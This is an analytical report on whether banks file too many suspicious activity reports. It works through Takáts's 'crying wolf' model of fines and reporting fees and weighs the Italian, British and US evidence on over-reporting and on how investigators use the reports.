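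Banks have also sometimes thought they had to report more than the rules required. According to WilmerHale, many believed regulators expected a report whenever a customer's smaller cash transactions added up to more than $10,000, so they reported restaurants and other small businesses that had ordinary reasons for making several deposits in a day. The October 2025 guidance on structuring was meant to correct that belief.

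### Who else pays for a needless report

The bank's $27 of labour doesn't include the work its report creates for other people. Investigators have more reports to search through, and FinCEN said when it released the new answers that banks should not spend resources on work that gives law enforcement nothing critical. The extra work for investigators is small, though, if they search the reports as records instead of responding to each one as it arrives.

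Customers can lose more. FFIEC expects banks to have criteria for closing an account after repeated reports, and WilmerHale writes that banks were expected to drop customers named in many reports. A restaurant that deposits its takings twice a day could lose its account this way without having done anything wrong. Hurley called that outcome unfair and economically destructive. The bank also loses some business when it closes an account, so the officer has a reason to hesitate, but a weak one if the customer is small.

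The regulators' statement of September 2026 lets banks explain such closures more openly, but Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* points out that it doesn't guarantee them legal protection for what they tell customers, so a cautious bank may still say little. Even prominent people can be reported by mistake. Takáts mentions that a bank falsely reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering.

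### Do supervisors punish single mistakes?

The FFIEC's general rule is not to criticise a bank for one missed report, and enforcement policy is similar. The Federal Reserve's *Federal banking agencies issue joint statement on enforcement of Bank Secrecy Act* (2020) says that isolated or technical violations generally don't lead to the enforcement actions that the law makes mandatory. FinCEN published its own enforcement criteria that same month. Money Laundering News' *Regulators Provide Greater Transparency into BSA/AML Enforcement Process* (2020) lists among them how serious and widespread the conduct was, whether the firm cooperated and whether it had broken the rules before. FinCEN also said that it would penalise violations of law, not departures from guidance.

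The enforcement record mostly fits these statements. U.S. Bank's failures lasted for years, and both regulators and LaFontaine's own staff had warned him about the caps. GAO found that examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for BSA violations each year from fiscal 2015 to 2018, but only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses in the compliance programme itself, which can force a regulator to take formal action. Three FinCEN penalties in a year is also very few for the more than 11,000 institutions that file SARs, even allowing for other regulators' actions. An officer who expects a multimillion-dollar fine for one honest mistake about a landscaper is almost certainly wrong.

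Takáts accepts that banks are formally fined for lacking proper procedures, but argues that the real test of those procedures is whether the bank reported what later looked suspicious. He has a point, because an examiner can only judge a system by looking at individual cases, and the officer doesn't know whether a report she misses will look like an isolated slip or part of a pattern. The Treasury's plans would not entirely remove this worry. Haque (2026) reports in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* that FinCEN's overhaul of supervision was still a proposal in October 2026. Hurley has also suggested two measures for judging a bank, and one is how rarely it misses something it should have caught.

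Still, banks don't report everything that worries them. If the 42% in the survey of 13 banks is typical, they decide against filing in more than half of the cases that reach a formal review.

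## How can heavier fines make reports less useful?

If fines frightened the Ohio bank enough, it would report nearly all of its doubtful cases. Takáts's model shows how investigators can end up knowing less even though they receive more reports. In the 2011 journal version of his 2006 paper, he summed up the result as "more reports can mean less information". He named the effect "crying wolf", after the fable of the boy who raised the alarm so often that nobody came when the wolf did.

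A bank can tell suspicious transactions from ordinary ones better than the government can, and it shares that knowledge by choosing which ones to report. If it reports everything, the government can't tell which transactions the bank found suspicious, even if investigators aren't overworked.

### The model

The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, and if it does, it sees a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. It then decides whether to report. A bank that hasn't monitored can't report, because it lacks the details the form requires. The model leaves out the report's contents, so the government learns only whether the bank filed one. The government then chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it prosecutes laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting a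 lawful transaction.

The values below are imaginary, and the unit is the cost of filing one report.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of transactions that are laundering | 0.01 |
| δ | Accuracy, the chance that the signal is right | 0.9 |
| m | Cost of monitoring a transaction | 2 |
| c | Cost of filing a report | 1 |
| k | Cost of investigation: a chance I of finding the truth costs kI² | 100 |
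| ρh | Harm that a prosecution undoes or prevents (harm h times the recoverable share ρ) | 2,000 |
| F | Fine for unreported laundering that the government later prosecutes | varies |

The cost of an investigation rises with the square of I, the chance that it finds the truth, so raising that chance from 80% to 90% costs 17 times as much as raising it from 0 to 10%.

### Why reporting everything is like reporting nothing

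Out of 10,000 transactions, 100 are laundering and 9,900 are lawful. The bank's signal is wrong one time in ten. If the bank monitors every transaction and reports only those with a high signal, it reports 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 of the lawful ones. The government therefore receives 1,080 reports, and about 8.3% of them concern laundering. Of the 8,920 transactions the bank doesn't report, only ten, or 0.11%, are laundering.

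More than nine in ten of these reports are false positives, yet they are very useful, because a reported transaction is about 74 times as likely to be laundering as an unreported one. If the chance of laundering is q, the government expects to gain qIρh from an investigation and to pay kI². Its best choice is

I = qρh / 2k

which in this example is ten times q. It therefore investigates a reported transaction hard enough to find the truth 83% of the time, and an unreported one only 1.1% of the time. It prosecutes 75 of the 90 reported launderers and almost none of the other ten, so about 75% in all.

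If the bank instead reports all 10,000 transactions, the reports don't help the government pick out likely launderers, because every reported transaction has the same 1% chance of being laundering. The government then does best to investigate each one just hard enough to catch a launderer 10% of the time, so it prosecutes ten of the 100 launderers. It would do as well with no reports, since it would face the same 10,000 transactions with the same 1% chance. It could investigate all of them as hard as it investigated the 1,080, but this would cost about 69 per transaction and recover about 17.

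In this example, reporting everything is worse than reporting nothing, because monitoring and filing cost money. Compared with no enforcement, selective reporting brings society a net gain of 5.4 per transaction, investigating without reports brings a gain of 1, and investigating with reports on everything brings a loss of 2.

### The lower and upper limits on the fine

The bank in the model doesn't care about the harm that laundering does. It compares what each course of action would cost it, given how hard the government investigates unreported transactions (I₀, here 1.1%). If p is the share of transactions with a high signal (here 10.8%), the expected costs are:

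- αI₀F if it doesn't monitor;
- m + pc + α(1−δ)I₀F if it monitors and reports only high signals;
- m + c if it monitors and reports everything.

| Fine | Doesn't monitor | Reports high signals only | Reports everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | **1.12** | 2.22 | 3.00 |
| 50,000 | 5.61 | **2.67** | 3.00 |
| 100,000 | 11.21 | 3.23 | **3.00** |

Monitoring and reporting selectively is cheaper than not monitoring if αδI₀F is at least m + pc. That gives the lower limit:

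F∗ = (m + pc) / αδI₀ = 2.108 / 0.0001009 ≈ 20,900

The upper limit comes from the bank's choice about a transaction with a low signal. Its chance of being laundering (q₀) is 0.11%, and the government would find this out 1.1% of the time. Multiplied together, the risk of a fine is about one in 79,600. Reporting the transaction anyway costs c, so the bank leaves it out only if the fine is no more than

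F∗∗ = c / q₀I₀ ≈ 79,600

The Ohio officer faced the same kind of calculation.

With a fine between 20,900 and 79,600, then, the government prosecutes about 75% of laundering. Above 79,600 the bank reports everything and the rate drops to 10%. It is also 10% if the fine is below about 2,340, because the bank doesn't monitor at all. (The formula printed in the 2006 paper for this last figure is missing a factor of α.)

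When the fine is between 2,340 and 20,900, neither the bank nor the government can settle on one course of action. If the bank doesn't monitor, the government investigates 10% of unreported transactions, and at that rate even a fine of 10,000 is enough to make the bank start monitoring. But once the bank reports selectively, the government cuts that rate to 1.1%, and the bank is then so unlikely to be fined that it has no reason to keep monitoring. Takáts considers only outcomes in which each side sticks to one choice, so his model has no solution for fines in this range.

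### When no fine works

A fine can work only if F∗ is no higher than F∗∗. The government's effort I₀ appears in both formulas and cancels out, and since p equals 1 − α − δ + 2αδ, the condition simplifies to

m ≤ c(1−α)(2δ−1) / (1−δ)

In the example, the right-hand side is 7.92 times c. Monitoring costs 2 and filing costs 1, so there is plenty of room.

Now suppose that monitoring costs 10. It would no longer be worth doing in the original example, because the bank's information is worth only about 6.5 per transaction to society. Suppose, then, that the recoverable harm doubles to 4,000 and the cost of investigation k doubles to 200. The information is now worth about 13, and the government's effort stays the same because the ratio of harm to cost has not changed. The lower limit rises to about 100,200 while the upper limit stays at 79,600, so any fine heavy enough to make the bank monitor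 also makes it report everything. The best the government can do with fines alone is to impose none and investigate without reports.

Charging banks for each report solves the problem. If the government charges 0.26, filing costs the bank about 1.26, and the two limits on the fine meet at roughly 100,500. With a charge of 0.5, any fine between 100,700 and 119,300 works. The charge helps because it raises the upper limit far more than the lower one. A selective bank pays it on only 11% of its transactions, so a charge of 1 would raise the lower limit by about 1,070. It would raise the upper limit by 79,600, because the bank would pay it on every doubtful transaction it reported to protect itself.

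### Moderate fines, and a price for reports

Takáts concludes that fines should be moderate and that banks may need to pay a fee for each report. He says fees are generally necessary in a version of the model where signals and monitoring effort are continuous. The money could be returned to the banking industry as a whole, because the fee works by making a bank pay for each additional report. Banks that file many reports would still lose money to banks that file few. He also suggests a period without fines for banks with a good reporting record.

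The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 for the heaviest possible penalties to deter crime. Takáts reaches a different conclusion because he sees banks as honest informants, and heavy penalties change what informants report. He adds that a government unsure of the right fine should choose a lower one. In the example, a fine that is far too low and one that is too high both lead to a prosecution rate of 10%, but the high one also wastes 3 per transaction on monitoring and filing.

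In Takáts's model, fines should also fall when laundering becomes more harmful. If the recoverable harm rises from 2,000 to 2,300, the government investigates harder, including transactions the bank didn't report. The bank is then more likely to be fined for laundering it failed to report, so the highest fine that doesn't make it report everything falls from 79,600 to about 69,200. A fine of 75,000 used to work but is now too high. Takáts therefore thought the heavier fines under the Patriot Act, the US law passed after the attacks of September 2001, were an understandable mistake.

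Cheaper filing can also do harm. Suppose the fine is 50,000 and new software cuts the cost of a report from 1 to 0.6. The upper limit falls to about 47,700, which is below the fine, so the bank switches to reporting everything. Its costs fall from 2.67 to 2.60 per transaction, while the government's prosecution rate drops from 75% to 10%. A fee could offset the saving, and Takáts suggests raising fees as technology makes reports cheaper.

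The upper limit depends on how much more it costs a bank to file a report than not to file one. By FinCEN's labour figures for 2019, documenting a decision not to file costs 44% as much as filing a report, so requiring banks to do it lowers the limit by 44%. In October 2025, regulators said that banks need not document these decisions. If banks believe them, the statement widens the cost difference somewhat as a fee on reports would, without costing anyone money.

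### Many reports and limited attention

The problem is easier to see when reports compete for an investigator's time, which can't happen with only one transaction. If investigators can look into 100 cases and choose them at random, they will find about eight launderers when choosing from the 1,080 selective reports, but about one when choosing from 10,000 reports.

Economists have studied this kind of crowding in advertising. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) models many senders competing for one person's attention, as with junk mail. She can't judge a message before opening it, so she opens some at random. The better she expects the messages to be on average, the more she opens. If postage goes up, the senders with the least to gain drop out, and she may open more of what is left. *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) explains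 that a higher cost of sending shifts the work of screening from receivers to senders, who know what the messages contain. According to Anderson and de Palma, Van Zandt argues that a small tax can leave both senders and receivers better off.

A fee therefore still makes sense when there are many reports, and the case for it may even be stronger for banks than for advertisers. An advertiser gains nothing from a letter nobody opens, so he sends fewer when people stop reading. A bank meets its duty by filing, whether or not anyone reads the report, so it keeps filing even when there are too many reports to read. But a flat fee removes the reports that matter least to the sender, which aren't always the ones that matter least to the reader. A money transmitter might decide not to report a small transfer, even though the report would have named a smuggler.

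### Reports with content

The assumption that a report has no content is too strong, because a real SAR has a narrative. If the government could see whether each report came with a high or a low signal, it could ignore the low-signal reports and still prosecute 75% of launderers. The only harm from reporting everything would then be the wasted filing costs, about 0.9 per transaction.

Takáts defends the assumption by arguing that a short report can't convey everything the bank knows. Also, if the government fined banks for marking a transaction "low" that later turned out to be laundering, a bank afraid of fines would mark everything "high", and the labels would become as uninformative as the reports.

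Ni, Zheng and Birge offer a way round this in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026). In their model, banks contribute to a shared detection system that gives each transfer a probability of being criminal. Once the truth is known, a strictly proper scoring rule credits each bank according to how good its estimate was. Under such a rule, a bank gets its best expected score only by stating what it believes. A simple example is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a crime and 0 otherwise. A bank that believes the chance is 8% expects a penalty of 0.074 if it says 8%, 0.25 if it says 50% to be safe, and 0.08 if it says zero.

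Under the paper's assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium when many banks take part, and banks in smaller groups have only a slight incentive to misreport. In a simulation, the scoring system achieved 87% of the best possible welfare, compared with 56% when banks had to share information without it and 54% when they didn't share at all. But Ni and colleagues are worried about banks reporting too little, because each bank bears the costs of its reporting while its competitors share the benefits. The system also depends on someone establishing the truth about the transfers it scores. Excessive reporting can therefore be avoided, but doing it this way takes far more checking than fining banks for missed reports.

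### Reports that investigators search later

In Takáts's model, the government uses a report only once, when it arrives. The model leaves out later searches, such as when a federal agent looks for the foreign trading firm and finds the report on the Ohio landscaper a year and a half after it arrived. She can find that report only because the bank filed it.

To include her in the example, suppose that later searches of the database find a fifth of the launderers in it whom investigators missed the first time. With selective reporting, 15 of the 90 reported launderers are still at large, so searches find three more, for a total of 78. If the bank reports everything, searches find 18 of the 90 still at large, for a total of 28. If it reports nothing, the total stays at ten.

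Reporting everything is then clearly more informative than reporting nothing, so that part of the argument fails. But selective reporting still leads to nearly three times as many prosecutions as reporting everything, because its reports still serve as alarms. Full reporting leads to more prosecutions only if nobody acts on reports when they arrive and investigators use them purely as records. Searches would then find 20 launderers with full reporting and 18 with selective reporting. To catch the extra two, banks would have to file another 8,920 reports, which cost more than twice the 4,000 in harm that the two prosecutions recover.

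### Penalties for false positives

Banks bear some cost when they report a lawful customer, for example if they close the customer's account and lose the business. In the model, this has much the same effect as a higher filing cost, so it would take a heavier fine to make banks report everything. There is still an upper limit, but it is higher than the basic formula gives.

A government could also fine banks directly for false positives. When laundering is rare, this differs little from charging a fee on every report, though it sounds fairer. In the example, 92% of reports based on a high signal are false positives, as are 99.9% of those based on a low signal. A bank would pay the fine on nearly all its reports, including most of the ones the government wants.

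### Criminals who adapt

Takáts also assumes that the amount of laundering and the accuracy of the signal are fixed. He counts deterrence only as part of the value of a prosecution, so in the model a lenient fine can't attract more criminals to a bank.

Low fines may attract crime, according to the model in *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022). In the model, a lax bank reports only the customers it has identified as criminal, while a strict bank also reports those it is unsure about. Criminals learn which banks are lax and go to them. A bank weighs this extra business against the expected fine, and may choose to be lax if its ordinary business earns little, because it then has less to lose. This weakens the advice to choose a lower fine when in doubt. It doesn't disprove the crying-wolf argument, though, because Gao and colleagues assume that the regulator investigates every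 report and finds every criminal among them, so extra reports can't hide anything.

Launderers can also put more effort into hiding. Rose and Jensen (2025), in *Transaction monitoring in search of professional money launderers*, find that heavier criminal penalties may for this reason reduce the amount of laundering that banks detect. If better hiding lowers the accuracy of the signal from 0.9 to 0.85 in the example, the useful fines run from about 14,300 to 31,600, and even the best of them gives a prosecution rate of only 46%. A fine of 50,000, which worked well before, now makes the bank report everything. (Takáts's paper states that the lower limit falls as the signal becomes more accurate, but by its own formula it rises here, from 14,300 to 20,900.)

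The idea that a fine can be too heavy is better supported than any specific limit. Nobody can observe how much laundering there is or how accurate banks' suspicions are, so theory can't settle whether real fines are already too high. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones, which is some evidence that fines are not already too high.

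## What is the evidence that banks over-report?

Takáts looked for signs of over-reporting ("crying wolf") in American figures from the years after SARs began in 1996. Total fines and restitution grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's own fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and credit unions also rose, by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. His model predicts this pattern when fines are too heavy.

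### Why falling prosecutions prove little

Takáts had only eight annual prosecution figures, all from one country, so he couldn't compare them with what would have happened under lower fines. Many things rose while prosecutions fell, so a rise over the same period isn't enough to show that something caused the fall.

The fall has other plausible explanations. For example, federal agents had more terrorism cases to work on after the attacks of September 2001, which could have held down the number of laundering cases regardless of what banks reported. Takáts argues that the government investigated laundering harder after 2001 and that diluted reports cancelled out the extra effort, but the figures fit both accounts.

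He also counted only cases in which money laundering was the most serious offence, so his figures left out cases where a SAR led to a conviction for a more serious crime. That omission could be large. *What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?* (Aziani and Nazzari, 2023) found that in Italy, only 10.5% of the new criminal proceedings that came from reports between 2010 and 2014 involved money laundering charges. Most of the others concerned crimes such as fraud, tax offences and loansharking.

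The comparison also assumes that the amount of laundering stayed the same. Takáts cites estimates that it stayed at about 8% of US GDP, but between 1995 and 2000, criminal earnings other than tax evasion fell from 2.8% to 2.3% of GDP, while tax evasion rose from 5.2% to 5.6%. If prosecutors bring laundering charges more often against drug dealers than against tax evaders, they may have had fewer cases to bring.

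A later study has the same weakness. A 2016 paper by David Burton and Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited by the Cato Institute, found that money laundering investigations and convictions by the FBI and the tax service moved in the opposite direction from the number of BSA reports. The extra reports may have been useless, or the agencies may have had other priorities.

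### Did Italian reports get worse as they multiplied?

Much of the statistical research comes from Italy, where officials grade the reports that banks file. The Italian FIU, part of the Bank of Italy, analyses each report and passes it to investigators, mainly the Economic Crime Police.

Aziani and Nazzari collected the official totals for 2009 to 2020. The number of reports that the FIU passed on rose sixfold, from 18,823 to 113,643 a year. Over the whole period, the police set aside 47.6% of the reports they analysed as irrelevant before any investigation began. (The paper's counts imply that this percentage refers to about 745,000 reports, although it says the police analysed 882,185.)

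The share of relevant reports was lowest when the police analysed the most reports. In 2012 they analysed 17,245 and found 71% relevant, or about 12,200. In 2017 they analysed 147,436 and found 19% relevant, or about 28,000. The police found more than twice as many relevant reports in 2017, but had to analyse more than eight times as many reports to find them.

Aziani and Nazzari say their results tentatively support the crying-wolf argument. However, 2012 and 2017 were both unusual years. In 2012 the police analysed only 28% of the reports they received, and may have picked the most promising ones. In 2017 they analysed 57% more than they received, because they were clearing a backlog. So the share of relevant reports could have dropped even if the banks' reports were as good as before. Aziani and Nazzari also point out that police resources probably couldn't grow as fast as the number of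 reports, so officers may have missed useful information.

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, tried to find out whether Italian banks had lowered the amount of evidence they needed before they filed. They studied the country's provinces from 2009 to 2012. Italy had just replaced fixed reporting criteria with a "risk-based" approach, which leaves more to the bank's judgement. They concluded that banks had lowered their threshold, and that false positives had risen while missed crimes had fallen.

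The evidence that banks over-report is weak. Nobody can observe a bank's reporting threshold, so dalla Pellegrina and colleagues estimated it from the number of suspicious transaction reports relative to the number of crimes recorded by the police, such as fraud, drug trafficking and usury. When reports rise faster than recorded crime, the estimated threshold falls. But better software or staff training could also raise the number of reports, so a fall in the estimated threshold shows little more than that banks filed more reports.

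Another problem is that the paper's text says police reports of laundering were more common where the threshold was lower, but its results table shows the opposite. Under the paper's own rules of interpretation, the table would mean that the banks' threshold was above the level that deters the most laundering, and that they therefore reported too little.

The researchers also looked at the share of analysed reports that the FIU dismissed. It rose from 7.5% in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009, then fell to 13.1% in 2010 and 4.0% in 2011, before rising to 5.4% in 2012. If banks had kept lowering their threshold for reporting, the share should have kept rising. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the fall to a new computer system that sped up the FIU's work. That could explain why the backlog shrank, but it's less clear why faster processing would lead the unit to dismiss a smaller share of the reports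 it analysed. The researchers had no data on missed crimes and inferred the decline in them from their model.

### What inspections do to reporting

It is more informative to compare banks that came under pressure with banks that didn't. Gara and colleagues did this in a 2019 study of 736 Italian banks, using data from 2012 and 2013, when supervisors inspected 325 of them. They compared the change in each inspected bank's reporting with the change at similar uninspected banks, and found that an inspection led to about 18% more reports.

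The Italian FIU grades each report from 0 to 5 for risk, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgement. The average inspected bank filed about 1.6 more low-grade reports per quarter and 1.7 more high-grade ones. About half of all the reports in the study had low grades, so the extra reports were roughly as good as the rest. If the inspected banks had simply become more defensive, most of their extra reports should have received low grades.

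Nearly all of the increase came from banks that supervisors disciplined after the inspection, with anything from a letter of reprimand to a fine. At the other banks, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

One finding does suggest defensive behaviour. Banks also grade their own reports, and after an inspection the share they marked high-risk rose by about seven percentage points, while the FIU's grades showed no clear improvement. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to look more diligent than they were. In the second case, the banks were exaggerating their suspicions, which makes their grades less useful for deciding which reports to read first.

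Supervisors didn't choose banks for inspection at random, and matching similar banks corrects only for differences the researchers could measure. All four researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy or its FIU, which carried out the inspections and graded the reports. The later journal version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), adds data on what investigators did with the reports, which partly addresses the worry about the grades. The increase again included reports relevant to investigators. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that inspected banks became better at screening, as well as trying harder.

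This is the best evidence against the view that any extra pressure makes reports worse. It doesn't show what much stronger pressure would do, because a letter of reprimand is far milder than the heavy fines Takáts warned about.

Supervisors can also compare a bank with its competitors. Gara and Pauselli (2020), in *Looking at ‘Crying Wolf’ from a Different Perspective*, estimated how many reports each Italian bank would be expected to file from each province, given its business there, the local risk of laundering and the local economy. They concluded that the banks' behaviour didn't necessarily fit the crying-wolf pattern. Their method is useful for finding banks that report much less than similar ones. But it can't show whether the industry as a whole reports too much, because the expected numbers are based on what banks actually file.

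### The Netherlands and the United States

Heavier pressure may have had a worse effect in the United States. In a 2009 study that Gara and colleagues summarise, Unger and van Waarden compared what happened when the Netherlands and the United States moved from fixed rules to risk-based reporting. Dutch reports became more informative, while American reports only increased in number. They linked this difference to bank supervision, which relied more on education in the Netherlands and more on harsh sanctions in the United States.

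This fits Takáts's argument, but a comparison of only two countries can't separate the effect of sanctions from the many other differences between them, including their legal systems and what their firms have to report. Dropping a fixed rule also reduces the number of reports automatically, because transactions that used to trigger a report no longer do. American SARs had depended on judgement since 1996, so their number had less scope to fall in this way.

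### Reading the reports themselves

A more direct way to check for over-reporting is to read a sample of reports and judge whether the law required each one. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, did this with help from the British FIU in *Anti-money laundering: the SARs regime* (2019). It called its study the first independent analysis of its kind in the UK.

Its staff read all 536 requests filed on five separate weekdays for consent to go ahead with a transaction. They also read 100 ordinary SARs that the FIU had picked at random. They judged each report against two standards. The first was the legal meaning of suspicion in Britain, which a court has defined as "a possibility, which was more than fanciful". The second was stricter and required the report to give at least one objective reason for the suspicion.

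| | Consent requests | Ordinary SARs |
|---|---|---|
| No suspicion in the legal sense | 15% | 13% |
| Suspicion, but no objective reason given | about 32% | about 55% |
| Suspicion with an objective reason | about 53% | 32% |

The reports in the first row look unnecessary. In one, a customer wanted to spend less than £100 of lawful money at an ordinary shop in Amsterdam. The firm worried that he might buy something lawful that a drug user could also use, and his account stayed frozen until the FIU gave consent. In another, an investigator at a large bank closed an automated alert because he saw nothing suspicious, but a second investigator then reported it without adding a reason. A third firm reported a customer who was buying a property with money from his parents' home country. He had documents showing where the money came from, but the firm had never handled a transaction from that country.

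The middle row is harder to interpret. These reports were weak, but British law requires firms to report on suspicion alone, so a firm that suspected something could be breaking the law by not filing. Such reports make up more than half of the ordinary SARs. Much of the poor quality that investigators complain about may therefore come from firms correctly following a very broad law.

The sample was small, especially for ordinary SARs. Chance alone could move the 13% for ordinary SARs by about seven percentage points either way, and the 15% for consent requests by about three. On the first day, 22% of the consent requests fell short of suspicion, compared with about 13% on the other four days combined.

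The staff also saw only what firms had written down. If a compliance officer had good reasons for suspicion but explained them badly, the staff would have counted her report as unnecessary. The Law Commission acknowledges that it didn't ask investigators what they thought of the reports. A report with no stated suspicion could still contain a phone number that an investigator needed.

The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, reported that the 15% amounted to 4,121 unnecessary consent requests between October 2015 and March 2017. Firms filed 634,113 reports of all kinds in those 18 months, so the unnecessary requests made up less than 1% of the total. Similarly, the British FIU's records show that it closed 2,015 consent requests, or about 9%, without a decision in the year to March 2018. Some lacked an essential detail, while others had been withdrawn by the firm or made by mistake.

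### What filers and agencies say

Many people who file reports say that a lot of the reports are defensive. Bankers have told a Cato Institute analyst privately that they file many reports "to be on the safe side". Dickson Minto, a law firm, told the Law Commission that it believed almost none of its reports were of general use. An association of lawyers who specialise in the proceeds of crime blamed defensive reporting on the low threshold for suspicion and the risk that individual employees could be prosecuted for failing to report.

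These people know how firms make decisions, but they would also benefit from lighter rules. An admission that a supervisor could hold against the firm is more convincing. When the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, evaluated Britain in 2018, some firms said they sometimes reported unusual transactions without analysing them further.

The agencies that receive the reports have made similar complaints. In 2005, FinCEN said financial firms were increasingly convinced they could avoid trouble by filing more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Britain's Serious Fraud Office told the Law Commission that the financial sector sent too many inappropriate consent requests. Agencies don't share the banks' interest in lighter rules, though an agency with a backlog may have its own reason to blame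 those who send the reports.

Filers may over-report because they misunderstand the law, as well as because they fear punishment. *It is best to say nothing at all*, a study that drew on interviews with compliance staff at British financial firms, found that many misunderstood the offence of tipping off a customer, and that this appeared to be a root cause of both poor reports and over-reporting. If so, clearer guidance might prevent some needless reports without any change in penalties.

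Two former detective superintendents, Tristram Hicks and Ian Davidson, and the criminologist Mike Levi warned the Law Commission not to conclude that the system wasn't working just because evidence was lacking. They said the authorities had failed to tell filers about excellent results from some reports, which may have led people to undervalue the reports.

### Why over-reporting is hard to measure

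A conviction can confirm that a report was right, but a report that leads to no conviction may have been right too. If the Ohio bank reports the landscaper and no investigator follows up, nobody will learn whether his money was criminal. If an investigator looks and finds nothing, the landscaper may be innocent or may have hidden the crime well.

Researchers therefore rely on grades of the reports, which depend heavily on who gives them and for what purpose. The Italian studies by dalla Pellegrina, Aziani, Gara and their colleagues contain four different judgements of reports from around the same time.

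| Judgement | Period | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| The FIU dismissed the report | 2012 | 5% |
| The police found it irrelevant | 2012 | 29% |
| The bank itself rated it low-risk | 2012–13 | 35% |
| The FIU rated it low-risk | 2012–13 | 50% |

The groups of reports aren't identical, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between 5% and 50%. Both figures came from the FIU, which evidently thought many low-risk reports were still worth keeping. A researcher could therefore call either 5% or 50% of the reports poor, depending on which of the FIU's judgements she used.

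By over-reporting, people may also mean different things: that the transaction was lawful, that the law didn't require the report, or that the bank filed it mainly to protect itself. A high rate of false positives, or reports on lawful transactions, doesn't prove that the reports were unnecessary under the law or defensive, since most reports were false positives even in the best outcome of the example based on Takáts's model. A bank can also file defensively on someone who turns out to be a criminal, and the investigator who reads the report can't tell why the bank sent it.

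A bank can file the right number of reports while over-reporting some activity and under-reporting other activity. Suppose it files 400 needless reports on shops that deposit cash and misses 400 suspicious wires abroad. Its total is what it should be, but it has made 800 mistakes. Something similar can happen across a whole country. In its 2018 evaluation of Britain, the Financial Action Task Force criticised both the low level of reporting in many sectors and the poor quality of many reports.

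Finding missed cases requires examining transactions that the bank didn't report, as U.S. Bank's staff did in their below-threshold testing. The Law Commission sampled filed reports, so its sample can't reveal missed cases.

### How much of the volume is defensive?

The best available figures for needless reports come from the Law Commission, which found 13% of ordinary SARs and 15% of consent requests to be needless. These figures don't measure defensive filing, because some of the firms that filed the reports may have misunderstood the law or explained a real suspicion badly. Defensive filing could also be more common than the figures suggest, since a frightened compliance officer can usually find enough in a file to meet the low legal standard for suspicion. Nobody can tell how many of the weak but lawful reports officers filed to protect themselves.

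The evidence doesn't justify any percentage for the United States. Applying the British 13% to the 4.8 million SARs of fiscal 2025 would give about 620,000 needless reports, but the two countries have different legal tests and different penalties for individuals. The American share of needless reports would also depend heavily on the few large firms that file most SARs, and none of these studies examined their reports. The testimony makes it very likely that some American filing is defensive, but doesn't support the claim that most of it is.

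The Law Commission recommended repeating its check regularly and on a larger scale, and said investigators should help judge the reports. A similar check on a random sample from the largest American filers would be a good start, although it would miss whatever those firms failed to report.

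## How often do investigators use the reports?

A report that a bank files only to protect itself can still help an investigator, so the amount of defensive filing doesn't show how useful the reports are. Critics often say that law enforcement follows up on only 4% of SARs. The US tax agency's criminal investigators say that almost 89% of their investigations have a report on the main subject. Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of reports and the second is a share of investigations.

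### Three measures that people confuse

Most published figures are one of the following:

- the follow-up rate, which is the share of filed reports that investigators act on;
- the origination share, which is the share of investigations that began with a report;
- the match share, which is the share of investigations in which some report on the main subject turns up, whether or not it helps.

Suppose the banks in one state file 1,000 SARs in a year, and detectives there open 50 cases, each with at most one SAR. Five of the cases begin because a detective read a SAR. In the other 45, the detectives already have a suspect, and when they search the SARs for the suspect's name, they find one in 39 cases. Four of those 39 SARs contain nothing new, so the detectives act on the other 35.

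| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up rate | 40 of 1,000 reports | 4% |
| Origination share | 5 of 50 cases | 10% |
| Match share | 44 of 50 cases | 88% |

If the banks file another 1,000 SARs on people nobody investigates, the follow-up rate falls to 2%, although the detectives have lost nothing. The match share would rise to 100% if a few of the extra SARs named the six remaining suspects, even if those SARs were useless.

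The number of detectives also limits the follow-up rate. If they can handle only 50 cases, with one report per case, they can follow up on at most 5% of 1,000 reports, even if every report describes a real crime.

### The tax investigators' figures

The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigation branch (IRS-CI) is one of the few agencies that track how their cases began. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 88.6% of the investigations IRS-CI opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one BSA filing on the main subject, and 11.7% began with such a filing.

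Of the investigations that began with a BSA filing, 89.3% began with a SAR, 9.2% with a CTR and 1.5% with Form 8300, on which businesses report large cash payments. About 10.4% of all investigations therefore began with a SAR, and about 1.1% with a CTR. IRS (2025), the agency's annual report on criminal investigation, counts 2,792 new investigations that year, so about 327 began with a BSA filing, including about 292 that began with a SAR.

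In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a Cato Institute critique, Anthony (2026) interprets the percentages differently, writing that SARs started 11.7% of the investigations and CTRs 9.2%. That share for CTRs would mean about 257 cases in 2025. But GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that only about 35 IRS-CI cases a year came from CTRs between 2020 and 2022, which fits a share of about 1%.

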